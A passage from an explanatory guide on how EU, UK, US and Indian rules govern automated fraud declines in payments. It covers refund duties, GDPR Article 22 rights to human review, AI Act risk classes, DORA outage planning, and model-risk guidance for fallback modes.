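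The EBA also has to draft new technical standards on strong authentication, transaction monitoring and the criteria for exemptions. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect these 12 months after entry into force. It isn't yet clear whether the new standards will keep Article 20's limits or its two-quarter rule.

The new regulation will increase the cost of some missed frauds. If a fraudster impersonates a consumer's own bank, that bank will generally have to refund the whole amount, provided the consumer promptly tells the bank and the police. This right to a refund doesn't cover romance and investment scams.

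This lowers the break-even precision for declines. If a bank currently loses an average of €100 on a missed fraud of this kind and would lose €300 under the new rules, the break-even falls from 20% to 7.7%, assuming a wrong decline still costs €25. The bank would then lose less on average by declining a payment with a 10% chance of being this kind of fraud than by approving it. The refund duty protects victims, but it also gives banks a reason to decline more legitimate payments.

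Banks will also have to share specified fraud information. According to Legal 500, a bank would have to assess such information before using it in a decision about its relationship with a customer. A bank therefore couldn't close an account solely because of a warning from another bank's faulty model.

Until the new rules apply, the current directive allows a bank to block a card if it suspects fraud and the contract permits it. The bank must unblock or replace the card once the reasons for the block no longer exist. After a data fault, the bank therefore has to find the cards it wrongly blocked and unblock or replace them.

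### When a refused customer is entitled to a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

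Whether an auto-decline falls under this rule depends on how significant its effect is. Refusing an €80 shoe order usually isn't significant enough, because the customer can pay another way. Refusing someone a basic bank account or locking them out of their wages probably is. The GDPR's explanatory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

A selfie check raises a further problem because biometric data used to identify a person belong to a specially protected category. A company can base a significant automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must also protect the person's rights.

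The explanatory text also mentions fraud monitoring as a purpose for which a law may authorise automated decisions. This covers a fraud model only if a law actually authorises the decision and protects the people affected.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU extended the rule to companies that only supply scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score for her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract.

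The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making the decision, the applicant might have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it didn't know. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose fraud score leads a bank to refuse an account, but this is an inference, because the ruling concerned creditworthiness.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court added that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula isn't enough. If a backup model or an emergency rule made the decision, describing the main model would be wrong, so the company needs to record which fallback mode was active.

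### What counts as human intervention

European data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful. Their guidelines on automated decisions call for a person who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. Somebody who routinely confirms the software's answer doesn't qualify.

Refusals that a fallback mode sends to a queue may therefore still fall under Article 22. If temporary staff see a vendor's score in red, have 30 seconds for each applicant and need a manager's permission to approve anyone, they may well be confirming automated decisions. The decision is much more clearly human if staff see the documents, can contact the applicant and can approve the account themselves.

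If the contract exception applies, a company can refuse somebody automatically and offer a human review afterwards. This takes less staff time than reviewing every case in advance, but the number of requests rises when a model fails. If an identity service wrongly refuses 200 people a day and 20% ask for a review, the 40 reviews take ten hours at 15 minutes each. A faulty update that wrongly refuses 2,000 people would produce 100 hours of work at the same rate, on top of the staff time needed for the fallback itself.

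The company also has to show that an automated decision is necessary for the contract. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use but wouldn't remove the right to human intervention.

The UK has already relaxed its version of this rule. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed significant automated decisions as long as the company tells people about the decision, lets them respond, and gives them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions still apply to specially protected data, such as the biometric data in a selfie check.

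The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, the company has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A reviewer who almost always follows the fraud score would be weak evidence of meaningful involvement. UK companies therefore have more freedom to keep auto-decline on, but they still cannot count a rubber-stamp review as meaningful human involvement.

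### Where fraud detection fits in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most fraud models and ordinary selfie checks escape this class.

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Model that assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Model that detects financial fraud | No, the entry on credit scoring exempts it |
| Check that a selfie matches the applicant's own document | No, the entry on biometric identification exempts it |
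| Search that identifies people at a distance without their involvement | Yes |
| Public authority's model that decides whether to grant or withdraw essential benefits | Yes |

The classification depends on what the system is intended to do. If a bank uses one score both to detect fraud and to assess whether applicants can repay a loan, the fraud exemption won't cover the second use. A search for duplicate faces during enrolment is harder to classify because it compares one person with many, but the applicant knowingly takes part, and the Act's definition of remote identification refers to people who aren't actively involved.

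For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

These articles describe much of what a good fallback mode needs, but they don't apply to a model used only to detect card fraud. They also don't specify when to stop a high-risk system or how many errors are too many. A bank that already follows them for its credit model could use the same controls for its fraud model.

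The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies to fraud and credit decisions if their effects are serious enough.

### Outages and suppliers

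The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment institutions and many other financial companies since January 2025. It covers their information technology, with or without AI. It does not cover merchants, though a vendor may have to accept DORA's terms in its contracts with banks.

Financial companies must have plans for continuing and restoring their services, and most must test those plans at least once a year. The tests must include switching from the main systems to the backups. If an outside supplier supports a critical or important function, the company also needs a plan for replacing that supplier without disrupting its business. Fraud scoring is probably such a function for a large payment company, though this depends on how much damage its failure would do.

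The processor in the running example could comply with DORA by having a tested plan that either approves unscored payments during an outage or sends them to a backup model. DORA doesn't prescribe failing open or failing closed, but it makes a company responsible for showing that its chosen method works. A company couldn't show this for a backup model that nobody has ever run in practice.

The company also has to send its supervisor a first report on any major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An hour-by-hour record of the fallback, such as the one kept during the imaginary app fault, would contain much of the information required for that report.

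DORA fits outages better than wrong scores, so the company needs a separate definition of when a wrong score becomes an incident.

### US model-risk guidance

US bank regulators address that problem through guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their best-known text, SR 11-7 from 2011, with SR 26-2, which puts more emphasis on matching controls to a model's importance and risk. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but still covers conventional fraud-scoring models.

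Both texts say banks should validate important models and monitor them in use, including by comparing predictions with real outcomes. For automatic declines, that comparison requires letting through a random sample of payments the model would decline, or finding another source of outcomes for declined payments.

SR 11-7 also told banks to have a contingency plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable or the vendor stopped supporting it. That advice is still sensible, but a bank also needs a plan for a model that keeps running after it has become inaccurate. The guidance doesn't set a decline precision at which a bank should switch a model off, and it isn't a binding regulation. A merchant or independent processor can use it as a checklist but has no duty to follow it.

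### India asks for plans against model failure

A clearer request for AI fallback comes from India, where in August 2025 a committee set up by the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published its *FREE-AI* report on the responsible use of AI in finance. The report recommends that financial institutions extend their continuity plans to cover declining model performance as well as ordinary system failures. It also recommends that they create fallback mechanisms and run regular drills to test both the fallback and the model's resilience.

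This advice covers failures that fall between an outage and a single bad score. A bank following it would rehearse a day when its fraud service responds to every request but declines three times as many honest customers as usual.

The report is a set of recommendations, so it doesn't itself bind Indian banks. Singapore's guidelines, described in the previous section, carry more weight because the supervisor issued them.
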